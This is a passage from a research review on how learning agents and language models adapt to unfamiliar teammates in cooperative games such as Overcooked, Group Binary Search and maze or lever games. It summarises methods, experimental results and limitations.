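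Algorithm Distillation's failure needs another explanation, because its context includes the recent steps of the current episode. It also worked in the single-agent tasks, where its average score rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The recordings in ICRL4AHT may improve too slowly. If an agent's score rises evenly from 0 to 40 over 146 episodes, it gains only about 1.4 points across the five episodes that fit in the context. Since each soup is worth 20 points, such a small trend would be hard to detect. But Nikulin and colleagues saw improvement with contexts that covered a similar or smaller share of each recording, 3% or less, so slow recordings alone probably don't explain the failure.

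A clearer difference is the number of tasks. The single-agent models trained on 10,000 tasks in one dataset and nearly 29,000 in the other, and Nikulin and colleagues state that in-context learning requires thousands. If each partner counts as a task, ICRL4AHT has only 80 per layout. Thirty-six were enough for CooT, but its training examples always show the best response's action, so it does not have to learn how an agent improves. Algorithm Distillation may therefore need many more partners than CooT, though nobody has tested this in Overcooked.

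The 80 training partners may also have needed much the same responses. If one way of playing works well with most of them, a model can predict good actions without learning to tell them apart. Jing and colleagues report how often partners choose different actions, but not whether they need different responses. *JaxAHT* found that the benefit of modelling a partner can depend on the task. Methods that build a description of the partner during play outperformed a plain learner in Overcooked, where the cooks need complementary roles, but they brought no benefit in a food-gathering game and did markedly worse in a small version of Hanabi.

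Agents with a restricted view can still coordinate with new partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained recurrent agents by reinforcement learning in five Overcooked layouts, using only observations from the agent's own position. Agents trained with partners of varied ability delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Similar agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08. Part of the benefit of memory may come from keeping track of the kitchen instead of the partner. These agents also learned by playing, so they could discover which observations were worth making.

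The models in ICRL4AHT had no such opportunity, which may have left them with uninformative contexts. A learner that sees only 25 squares and keeps out of its partner's way may record very little of what the partner does. More episodes of the same behaviour would add little, which would fit the weak effect of longer contexts. In PACE's divided kitchen, agents also did not look at their partners until training rewarded them for it. CooT can see its partner throughout, so even a low-scoring episode shows it how the partner plays.

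This account is still conjecture, because neither project has tested its models in the other's setting. Training CooT with a 5 × 5 view would show how much it depends on seeing the whole kitchen. Filling the contexts of ICRL4AHT's models with games that a competent agent played with the same partner would show whether the models can use good evidence.

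## When the partner and the environment are both new

When the environment is new as well as the partner, the learner has to work out which of the two caused a bad episode.

Suppose a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen puts two onions in a pot and waits for its partner to add the third, but the partner never does. The partner may be filling a different pot out of habit, in which case the cook should fetch the last onion itself. Or a counter may keep the partner from reaching the pot, in which case the two need to divide the work differently. A cook that had practised in this kitchen would know which places its partner can reach, and could attribute the rest of its partner's behaviour to habit.

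The three-block game shows how much a second unknown can cost. Earlier, the learner knew which actions belonged to the same block. Suppose instead that the six actions form three pairs at random and the learner doesn't know the pairs. A failure then rules out the action it tried, but not the other action in that block, because the learner can't tell which one that is. The best possible average scores are:

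| Episode | Blocks known | Blocks unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The learner may now need five episodes instead of three, although the partner is no harder to play with.

One way to handle both unknowns is to keep a single belief over pairs of task and teammate. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, give their agent a list of K such pairs, m₁ to m_K. After each action a, the agent makes an observation z and updates its belief:

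new p(mₖ) ∝ p(mₖ) P(z | mₖ, h, a),

where h is the history so far. The agent sees neither the full state, nor its teammates' actions, nor any reward. In tests covering 11 kinds of problem, it could usually work out both the task and the teammates while helping them. This is real adaptation during play, but only among combinations already on the list. If any of ten teammates could be doing any of ten tasks, the list needs 100 entries.

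The Overcooked experiments below pose a different problem, because the learner can see an entire new kitchen and the rules never change. It doesn't need to explore the kitchen, but it does need a policy that works there. The partner's policy stays hidden until the partner acts. An agent can therefore do well in new kitchens by being robust from the start, without learning anything about its partner.

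### Varied kitchens with a single partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, argue that varied environments can teach an agent to cooperate with new partners, even if it trains only with itself. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is self-play in a different kitchen each episode. It looks for the policy π that maximises

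E[S(π, π, m)],

where S is the team's score and the average is over kitchens m. The usual alternative keeps one kitchen and varies the partner. An example is fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents saved at several stages of their training.

Jha and colleagues first compared the methods in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one arrangement settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with partners that settled on the opposite one. FCP agents can play with partners that use either convention but fail when the arrangement changes. CEC agents scored 0.931 with new partners on a new arrangement, where perfect play would score 0.955.

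However, CEC did much worse when the game had more solutions. When a second pair of squares also earned points, its score on the original arrangement fell to 0.404. That was still higher than FCP's 0.251, but the drop suggests that varied environments help less when there are more conventions to choose from.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, all solvable. CEC trained on kitchens with the same walls as the standard ones but never on the standard kitchens, so only the placement of objects in the standard kitchens was new to the agent.

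CEC agents outscored agents trained specifically on the standard kitchens when each was paired with separately trained copies. FCP and E3T both scored zero in 100 new kitchens from the generator. E3T is a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains a network to predict them. Another 100 million steps of training in one standard kitchen raised CEC's score there but lowered it in the new ones.

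The researchers then had 80 people play Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with these players than FCP did, but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen being tested. The players still rated CEC the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of others' way.

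Such a norm would help with almost any partner, so the agent doesn't need to learn about a particular one. Random kitchens also put the agent in many positions, which may explain much of the result, as it did when Gessler and colleagues widened the range of starting positions. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents followed a fixed route round the central counter, while CEC agents moved more freely between the pots and supplies.

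CEC has a memory, and without it the agent failed to learn even the grid game. But the memory resets at the end of every episode, so CEC can adapt to a partner within an episode but can't carry what it learned about them into the next one.

### Adding varied partners

Jha and colleagues also varied the partner and the kitchen together by training E3T on generated kitchens. The average score in the standard kitchens was 28, compared with 131 for plain CEC. They thought that the partner's random moves, combined with constantly changing kitchens, required a larger network and longer training.

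*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, gets the combination to work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Training has two stages:

1. Several partners train separately by self-play on generated kitchens, exactly as in CEC. The pool contains six of them, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, so it includes both weak and strong players.
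2. A new agent, the cooperator, trains with partners drawn from this pool, again on generated kitchens. The partners no longer learn. The cooperator maximises E[S(π_c, π_p, m)], where the average is now over both partners π_p and kitchens m.

The partners in the pool have different conventions, although all of them trained on varied kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some carry an onion clockwise round the kitchen and others carry it anticlockwise. Varied environments alone therefore did not remove arbitrary habits. But on a measure of how much partners' choices differ within a pool, this one averaged only 0.30, about the same as FCP's pool (0.31) and well below that of CoMeDi (0.43), a method designed to produce varied partners.

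CECP also trains the cooperator to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network compresses the episode so far, τ, into a vector z. From z and the cooperator's own action a_c, a second network predicts the next state s′. The loss is

L = −log p(s′ | z, a_c),

and the cooperator maximises its score minus λL, where λ sets how much prediction counts.

The next state depends on both cooks' actions, but the network is given only one of them. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. It may drop the onion in, which changes the pot's contents, or walk on to another pot, which changes its own position. Without evidence about this partner, the network might give each outcome a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of ln 2 = 0.69. If earlier moves show that this partner uses the nearer pot 90% of the time, the loss can fall to 0.33. Training therefore favors keeping evidence about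 the partner in z. The policy also takes z as input, so it can use that evidence to choose its actions.

Unlike PACE, which trains a network to identify its partner, this method needs no partner labels and doesn't reward the cooperator for seeking out information. The prediction loss covers only one step at a time, so the network needs to learn about the partner only what improves short-term predictions. Often the current position is enough, since any cook with a finished soup will usually head for the serving area. Removing the prediction loss clearly lowered scores with separately trained copies, but Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the loss helps.

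They also write that nobody had successfully combined the two kinds of variety before, but *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) had already described a method that chooses partners and kitchens together. The method generates partners during training and picks those near the limit of what the learner can currently handle. It beat its baselines on *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to test agents with unknown partners in unfamiliar kitchens. CECP's comparisons don't include this method.

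### How well the combination works

Zhang and colleagues first separated the two unknowns in a foraging game, in which two agents on a grid must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers tested each method with familiar and new partners, and with familiar and new goal positions.

Every method did well when the partner and the environment were both familiar. Ordinary self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new goal positions well but scored lower with new partners. When both were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP, the only method that coped.

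This supports half of Jha and colleagues' claim. Training in varied environments taught agents to handle new ones, which varying only the partners did not. But it did not reliably prepare agents for new partners, at least in a game where an agent and its partner must agree on one of two equally good goals.

The methods ranked in the same order in Overcooked. CECP beat every baseline on average across the five standard kitchens, although it had trained in none of them and most of the baselines had trained separately in each. In 100 new generated kitchens, the methods trained on a single kitchen failed, and CECP again beat CEC. Both CEC and CECP used Jha and colleagues' generator, so the walls in the new kitchens were again familiar to them. The partners in these tests were separately trained copies of the same method. CECP also scored highest with networks that imitate human players, which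 are less like the partners it trained with.

Seventy-three people then played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each played one 200-timestep episode with each of six agents (CECP, CEC, FCP, PACE, CoMeDi and MEP) in random order. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptive and said it was less frustrating and got in their way less than the others.

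The study is a good test of a first meeting with a real stranger. But it leaves out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC when playing with people in the earlier study, so it doesn't show that CECP is better than the strongest specialist. It is also a poor test of PACE, which again had only one episode and a full view of the kitchen.

### What the agent learns about its partner during an episode

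CECP's memory comes to reflect who it is playing with. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the partner's stage of training (early, middle or late) from the vector z. The classifier's accuracy was above chance and rose during the episode. The same test on CEC's memory showed no such rise, which makes sense because CEC only ever plays with a partner exactly as skilled as itself. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* similarly argues that modelling a partner helps only when the agent's best policy depends on the partner's hidden traits.

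With people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how experienced they said they were at the game.

To check whether this information affects what the agent does, Zhang and colleagues looked for states that CECP had reached repeatedly with partners at all three stages. For each state s, they calculated

I = ⅓ Σ KL(π(a | s, k) ‖ π̄(a | s)),

where k is the partner's stage, π(a | s, k) gives how often the agent chose each action with such partners, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. If the agent ignores its partner's skill, I should be close to zero. To allow for chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the partners' stages shuffled. The real values were significantly higher in all five kitchens.

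In one such state in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion, and the further pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, which is efficient if the partner brings the third. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the further pot and complete that soup itself.

So CECP does adapt, but the evidence only shows it adapting to a partner's broad skill within an episode, not to the partner's conventions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that z captures a partner's general skill level better than its specific intentions. Some of the difference in behaviour could also come from timing, since a team with a weak partner may reach the same state later in the episode.

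CECP is a strong starting point for few-shot coordination, but none of its tests shows whether a second episode with the same partner goes better than the first. Its training objective counts the score of a single episode, so it gives the agent no reason to remember a partner from one episode to the next.

In the second track of ICRL4AHT, Jing and colleagues ran many episodes with new partners in new kitchens, after training each model on one related layout. Algorithm Distillation averaged 2.6 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random play. Both models played poorly from the start, and neither clearly improved with practice.

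### Joining specialists for a new task

In the work above, one learner adapts to a partner that already knows what to do. *Few-Shot Teamwork* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder problem in which nobody on the team has done the task before. In its example, two defenders who trained together in defensive drills and two attackers who trained together in attacking drills must play a full match of five-a-side football on the same side.

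The problem has a source stage and an adjustment stage. In the source stage, each of M groups trains on its own task for N_S steps, without knowing about the other groups' tasks or the target task. In the adjustment stage, members of these groups form a new team and practise the target task for N_A steps, and only the team's score after this practice counts.

Fosong and colleagues give two reasons to study this. One is to save training. If a team would need N steps to learn the target task from scratch, the divided approach is worthwhile when

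M × N_S + N_A ≪ N.

Here N_A might still be in the millions. The other reason is to let strangers work together on something new. In that case, N_S can be as large as necessary, but N_A should be in the tens or hundreds. If each step is one move, N_A would then be less than three 400-step episodes of Overcooked.

Such a short adjustment is possible only if the old skills carry over. Fosong and colleagues therefore assume that in some situations, some agents can best play the target task by acting just as they did in their source tasks. A defender near its own goal, for instance, can do what it did in the drills. They expect methods based on partner types to help little, because the agents know nothing about the tasks their new teammates trained on.

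Unlike the tests of CEC and CECP, this problem requires adaptation by definition, because the first attempt doesn't count. Learning from the practice is also harder, because every teammate changes during it. Fosong and colleagues state the problem but report no experiments.

*Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (2023) offers one way to make use of old skills. Each agent has a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how far its current situation D falls within its expertise. The agent then sets the randomness of its actions to

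T = T_base × β^(1−D).

With β above 1, an agent sticks to what it knows in familiar situations and explores more in unfamiliar ones. The football defender would experiment mainly when it was far up the pitch.

### Carrying knowledge of a partner to a new task

If the same partner appears in several tasks, some of what the learner finds out about it should stay useful. A convention for one kitchen may not apply in the next, but a partner who can't lift a heavy box in the kitchen can't lift it in the bedroom either. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, by Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, therefore estimates what a partner can do and keeps the estimate between tasks.

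The method, CE-CM, describes a partner by a list of capabilities, each either present or absent. After every task, it goes through four steps:

1. Draw 500 possible lists at random, with each capability present 80% of the time.
2. For each list, plan how the team would have done the task if the partner had exactly those capabilities.
3. Keep the lists whose plans come close to what the team actually did, and add them to those kept from earlier tasks.
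4. Treat a capability as present if more than half of the kept lists include it.

The agent then plans the next task for both team members but carries out only its own part. If a task never uses a capability, that capability doesn't affect which lists remain. The estimated probability that the partner has it therefore stays near 80%, and the agent keeps assuming that the partner does.

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested this in a simulated home, where a robot and a person tidy up together. The person can have any combination of 20 capabilities, such as being able to put things down in the bedroom, which makes about a million possible lists. One simulated person could do almost everything, while another could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Both could correct the robot whenever its action didn't fit their plan.

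At first, the robot's partners had to correct about 75% of its actions. Over five tasks, the share fell below 30% with the more capable person and below 5% with the less capable one, probably because fewer plans work with a person who can do less. A robot that always assumed its partner could do everything did not improve in this way.

This is few-shot adaptation in the full sense, with a new task each time and a measured improvement over five episodes. The case is also favourable because the robot knows the goal of every task, action costs largely determine the best plan, and the corrections ensure that what the robot observes reflects the person's real abilities.

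In Overcooked, the agent's estimates of its partner's capabilities improved, but their teamwork mostly didn't. The agent learned from five of nine tasks, which combined three kitchens with three recipes. By then it was wrong about roughly two of the partner's ten capabilities. It assigned the partner far fewer jobs the partner couldn't do, including in plans for the four remaining tasks. However, two of the three types of partner had to correct the agent almost as often as before, and the third only slightly less often. The agent could know what its partner was able to do without knowing which of several good plans the partner would follow.

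The estimate can also recover from a change of partner. When a different type of partner took over after five tasks, the error eventually fell to about one capability in ten.

The methods had more difficulty with people. Fifteen participants each played 15 episodes with a fixed assistant, under restrictions that matched the three types of partner, and the researchers later applied their methods to the recordings. CE-CM rarely found a plan that resembled what people had done, so it often couldn't update its estimate. A second version, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them is close to what the person did.

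| Partner's restriction | CE-CM, share of capabilities wrong | CE-CM-Div, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can't handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Can't cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Can't handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The second version is much better, but its errors are still large. The first and third types each lack three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have an error of 0.30. After five tasks with real people, the estimates were barely better than that guess.

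## Language models with unfamiliar partners

The learners described so far had learned little beyond the game they trained on. A language model starts with broad knowledge of how people behave, including published conventions for games such as Hanabi. It can often talk to its partner, and it can write notes to read before the next episode, so its context can hold conclusions such as "this partner always goes left" as well as the raw record of past play.

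Any of these advantages could make a few episodes enough to coordinate with a new partner. In the three-block game, one message to the partner would replace all the trial and error. A learner that couldn't send messages might still have prior knowledge of which block people tend to choose first, and a note would record the block the pair settled on for their next meeting.

Language models change quickly, so each result below applies only to the models tested. Most of the failures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and tests of models from the second half of 2026 gave different results.

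### Ten games with the same group

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tests whether groups of models improve with repeated play. In its game, Group Binary Search, each player privately submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they all get the same feedback, either directional ("too high" or "too low") or numerical ("too high by 25"). The game ends when the total is right or after 15 rounds.

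A session has ten games with the same players, five with each kind of feedback. The target changes every game, so the players mainly carry over how they divide up corrections. Suppose three players' total is 20 too low. If each adds 20, they end up 40 too high, and if each then subtracts 40, they are 80 too low. To avoid this, either everyone has to correct by less than the full error or some players have to keep their numbers the same.

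Maini and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with human players in 18 sessions from a 2011 study by Roberts and Goldstone. The models played with the same targets and group sizes, from 2 to 17 players. Most model groups consisted of copies of one model, and each player's context contained the record of all earlier games.

Human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game under directional feedback and 0.57 fewer under numerical feedback, a total drop of about 3.6 and 2.3 rounds between the first and fifth games of each kind. Under directional feedback, the models' trends ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds per game to 0.31 more, and none was clearly different from zero. Most were also flat under numerical feedback, although Gemini needed 0.89 more rounds with each successive game when it reasoned step by step.

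The table gives the average number of rounds per game, counting unsolved games as 15. The models in it reasoned step by step before each guess.

| Players | Small groups, numerical | Small groups, directional | Medium groups, numerical | Medium groups, directional | Large groups, numerical | Large groups, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
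| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

A flat trend doesn't always mean bad play. Both DeepSeek models needed fewer rounds than people did in medium groups, and in small groups with directional feedback, so they had less room to improve. Gemini used all 15 rounds in every large-group game with numerical feedback, so the 15-round limit would have hidden any progress. The clearest failures to learn are between these two cases. For example, in small groups with numerical feedback, Llama needed more than twice as many rounds as people and still didn't improve reliably.

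One reason was overreaction. Let eₜ be the group's error after round t, and let b be the change in the total for each unit of error. The next error is then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 + b)eₜ,

so b = −1 corrects the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.77 and model groups −1.39. A group that starts 100 too high and reacts at the human rate is next 23 too high, then 5, then 1. At the models' rate, it is 39 too low, then 15 too high, 6 too low and 2 too high.

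Some people also learned to keep their number fixed, which leaves fewer players to coordinate. In games with numerical feedback, 19% of human players in large groups kept the same number for the whole game, compared with 4% in small groups. No model did this, and most kept changing their numbers even when the total was nearly right.

The set-up may have made learning harder for the models. Copies of one model with similar histories sometimes submitted identical numbers, and three players who submit the same number can only reach totals divisible by three. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but didn't improve performance. When the models reasoned step by step, Maini and colleagues kept only the guesses in the context to save space, so a player that worked out how the others were reacting would have lost that conclusion by the next round.

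Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its guess when it gave a coherent reason. Over the full training, the model went from almost never repeating a guess to almost always repeating it. Versions from the middle of training often solved more games, in fewer rounds. So constant switching hurt performance, and training can reduce it. But the results don't show that the models can learn from their group, because the training took place before the games.

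Holding still, or repeating the same choice, also helps with two players. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a ten-round game in which a pair scores a point whenever both choose the same one of five levers. Each player sees the levers under its own random numbering, so the players can't use the numbers to coordinate. If both guess at random until they match and then repeat their choices, they average 6.4 points. If one holds still while the other tries each lever in turn until they match, they average 8, the highest average possible. Paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 scored 7.2, somewhat better than random guessing, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 6.1, which is no better.

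### Forming a convention in ten rounds

The same paper tests whether models can agree on a code through practice, by extending the game with the cat, the dog and the light to ten rounds with the same partner. Alice sees which of two levers is correct and can signal with a square or a circle, or give up 5 points to show Bob the answer. A right guess still earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Showing the answer every time therefore guarantees 50 points, while a pair with a working code can earn up to 100.

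When paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, so these two models from late 2025 could usually establish a code and keep it. Grok 4.1 Fast fell below the safe score in 4% of episodes and GPT-5.2 in 16%.

Different models had more trouble with each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also had five models write programs to play the game, and programs by different models averaged only 25 points together. Those by Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 with one another but −6 with the other models' programs. In a harder version, Alice presses a button without knowing which signal it produces, which rules out codes based on the signals' names. Programs by different models averaged 51 in this version, about twice as much, although both averages are uncertain. Programs probably did worse in the original version because they relied on a code that looked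 obvious without checking whether their partner used it. In the harder version, Gemini's programs scored 90.5 with one another, which is what a pair gets by taking a guaranteed half point in the first round, learning the code from the result, and scoring 10 in every later round.

An instruction that helps at a first meeting can prevent this kind of learning. When the researchers told models to avoid arbitrary conventions, every pair they tested in the one-round game chose the safe 5 points. In the ten-round game, the same instruction made GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast play safe in every round and score 50. Any code they could have formed would have been arbitrary, so GPT-5.2 gave up 33 points and Grok 4.1 Fast gave up 46.

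Newer models also often assume a shared code when they first meet a partner. In the one-round game, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the answer in only 6% to 11% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned. Between little reasoning and a lot, the share rose from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5 and from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5. None of these models played the ten-round game, so the results don't show how quickly they would recover from a wrong assumption. Some of Chirra and colleagues' OvercookedV2 programs, written by the later Claude Fable 5.1, could recover from one.

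### When partners can talk

Partners who can talk should need less practice, since they can agree on a code. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models on 6 × 6 mazes. Two agents each get a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move but can communicate however they like, for up to 50 turns.

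The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left when the agents stop. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps, to separate maze-solving from teamwork. About half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the half-maps. Almost all scored lower when working with a copy of themselves than they had alone. Scores tended to fall the most for smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, did far worse than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

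Some pairs failed because their messages relied on a convention they hadn't agreed on. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the agents didn't notice the mismatch at first. The reasoning model o3 avoided such problems by defining its coordinates in its first message, stating where the route started and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant.

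Results depended on which model spoke first. When a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one then took over, the weaker model's team did much better. A team can therefore benefit from a convention that one of its members would not have proposed.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Each conversation covered a single maze, so the study measures how well agents establish a common language at a first meeting, but not whether a pair that confused its coordinates would avoid the mistake in the next maze.

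*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studies repeated conversations using reference games, in which players must make clear to each other which item they mean. Human pairs gradually shortened their descriptions and settled on their own wording. Pairs of multimodal models, which take images as well as text, put in the same effort throughout.

The models often reused each other's words, but this must have come from their similar vocabulary rather than adaptation, because the overlap was just as high in artificial pairs with no shared history. In human pairs, the overlap in key words grew with shared experience. The models still succeeded at the task, so success over many rounds is not enough to show that two agents have learned anything about each other.

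### Predicting a partner and adjusting to one

An agent may know what its partner will do and still fail to act on it. Riemer and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper, cited by Maini and colleagues, that many tests of whether language models understand other minds measure only literal prediction of another agent's actions. Coordination needs functional adaptation, in which the model changes its behaviour to suit the partner. In the three-block game, a learner that correctly predicts the partner's second block but keeps playing the first would pass a test of prediction but score nothing in the game.

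*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured both abilities in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the models repeatedly chose between two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. A fixed opponent poses much the same learning problem as a fixed partner, even though the players' interests differ. The model has to estimate the probabilities from past rounds and then choose the action with the higher expected payoff.

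To find out what a model had inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear predictor that estimates the opponent's strategy from the network's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. The models also became worse at updating, and by round 10 the changes in their internal estimates matched the changes Bayes' rule requires less than half as well as they had at the start.

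The models still had enough information to play well. In about 95% of games, choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed nearly all the rest.

However, some of this gap has nothing to do with the opponent. In an example prompt from the paper, the player's payoffs are 9.6 or 7.9 for B and 4.2 or 4.4 for A, so B is better whatever the opponent does, yet the sample history shows the player choosing A in rounds 2 and 8. If all the payoffs are drawn at random, half of such games have one action that is always better, and a player that gets those wrong has failed at comparing numbers. The prompt also told the models to reply with only the letter of an action, which left no room for written reasoning.

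Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a good deal but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. More direct help worked better in Choi and colleagues' test, where Qwen2.5-7B chose between two question-answering agents. When one agent was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the model ended up favouring the worse one in half of the runs. Giving it the formula for balancing exploration against results reduced this to 23%, and giving it each agent's already calculated score reduced it to zero.

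A model given a score for each action only has to compare the scores, but a model given an estimate of the opponent's strategy has to calculate them first. For models like these, an outside program that uses what they know about a partner to calculate a value for each action might help more than a better description of the partner.

### Notes carried between trials

The most recent study, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Five agents play together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and some hidden rules stay the same throughout, and the agents can't talk. After each trial, an agent rewrites its notes as a short list of lessons and plans. A program also records the rules the agent has established by experience, so any improvement may not be due to the notes alone.

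In one of the two games, agents earn points by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river. Cleaning requires the right pair of tools. Seven of the 16 ordered pairs work, each in a different way, and the agents have to discover them by trying. There are about 58 million possible sets of rules, so the agents can't work out the right one from general knowledge.

Nearly every model scored higher in the second trial than in the first. Almost all the tool pairs that agents learned came in the first two trials. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its improvement through the fifth trial, but several other models peaked in the second and then declined. These models improved much faster than the older models in Group Binary Search, whose curves were flat. However, the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Guo and colleagues tested only three sets of rules per game.

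The later decline is weaker evidence about coordination, because each agent was rewarded only for its own apples. Some agents noted that others would clean the river and decided to harvest instead. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two of the open models cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. With a shared reward, an agent would gain nothing by leaving necessary work to others. It might still leave the cleaning to a few specialists, but as a sensible division of labour.

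Two findings should carry over to pure cooperation. The first is how quickly agents used experience from one trial to play better in the next. The second is that Claude Opus 5.5 watched which tools its teammates used and chose one that complemented them, which is useful whether or not the agents share a reward.

Claude Opus 5.5 also adjusted its behaviour in teams of five different models. When another agent wasn't cleaning, it wrote "D never cleans. My best role is clearing G0" and did more of the cleaning itself, which lowered its own score. In the second game, apples grow back faster if the agents leave other apples nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the apples it left "mostly go to others", and stopped leaving them. In both games its actions followed from what it had written about its teammates, unlike those of the smaller models that Sobotka and colleagues tested.

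OpenSocialJax doesn't separate what the agents learned about the rules from what they learned about each other. An agent that has worked out the tools would do better in the second trial even with four strangers. To separate the two, researchers could replace the teammates between trials while keeping the map, the rules and the agent's notes. Any drop in score relative to a team that stays together would show how much the agent's success depended on knowing its partners.

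## Partners that change or adapt in return

Most of the experiments so far kept the partner's policy fixed throughout the test. Real partners change their habits, hand over to someone else, or respond to what the learner does. After a change, some of what the learner had inferred about its partner is wrong. Partners that respond to the learner are even harder to adapt to, because the learner's own adjustments can cause the next change.

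### When a new partner takes over

Ma and colleagues tested PACE in its divided kitchen over ten episodes, replacing its partner after the fifth without telling the learner. Its success rate over all ten episodes was 0.435, compared with 0.553 over five episodes with a steady partner. Two baselines stayed at about 0.12. If PACE also achieved 0.553 in its first five episodes, it averaged only about 0.32 in the last five.

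PACE had trained only with partners that never change, so the researchers added a rule for this test. With Rᵢ as the score in episode i, the learner erases its context and starts again if

Rᵢ < c × (highest score so far) + (1 − c) × (lowest score so far).

They set c to 0.8. With c = 1, any score below the best so far would cause a reset, and with c = 0 no score would.

The rule reacts only after a bad episode, so the learner usually has at least one after a switch. The rule can also erase the context when it shouldn't. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, every failure after the learner's first success falls below the threshold of 0.8 and erases the context, even if a steady partner's random moves caused it. Unless the record of scores also restarts after a reset, the same happens when the learner fails an episode but finds out what its new partner wants.

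CooT's context holds only the last five episodes, so episodes with the old partner gradually drop out and it needs no such rule. *CooT* reports switches in Coordination Ring between partners that preferred to keep moving, preferred to stand still, or avoided picking up dishes. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach the score it normally gets with the new partner. For the first few of those episodes, most of its context still came from the old partner.

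### Changes within an episode

*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studies teams whose members can change mid-episode. When a hidden countdown of random length runs out, a new set of teammates takes over and a new countdown begins. TALENTS handles these changes through its fixed-share update, while the paper's method, Fastap, trains a network to recognise them.

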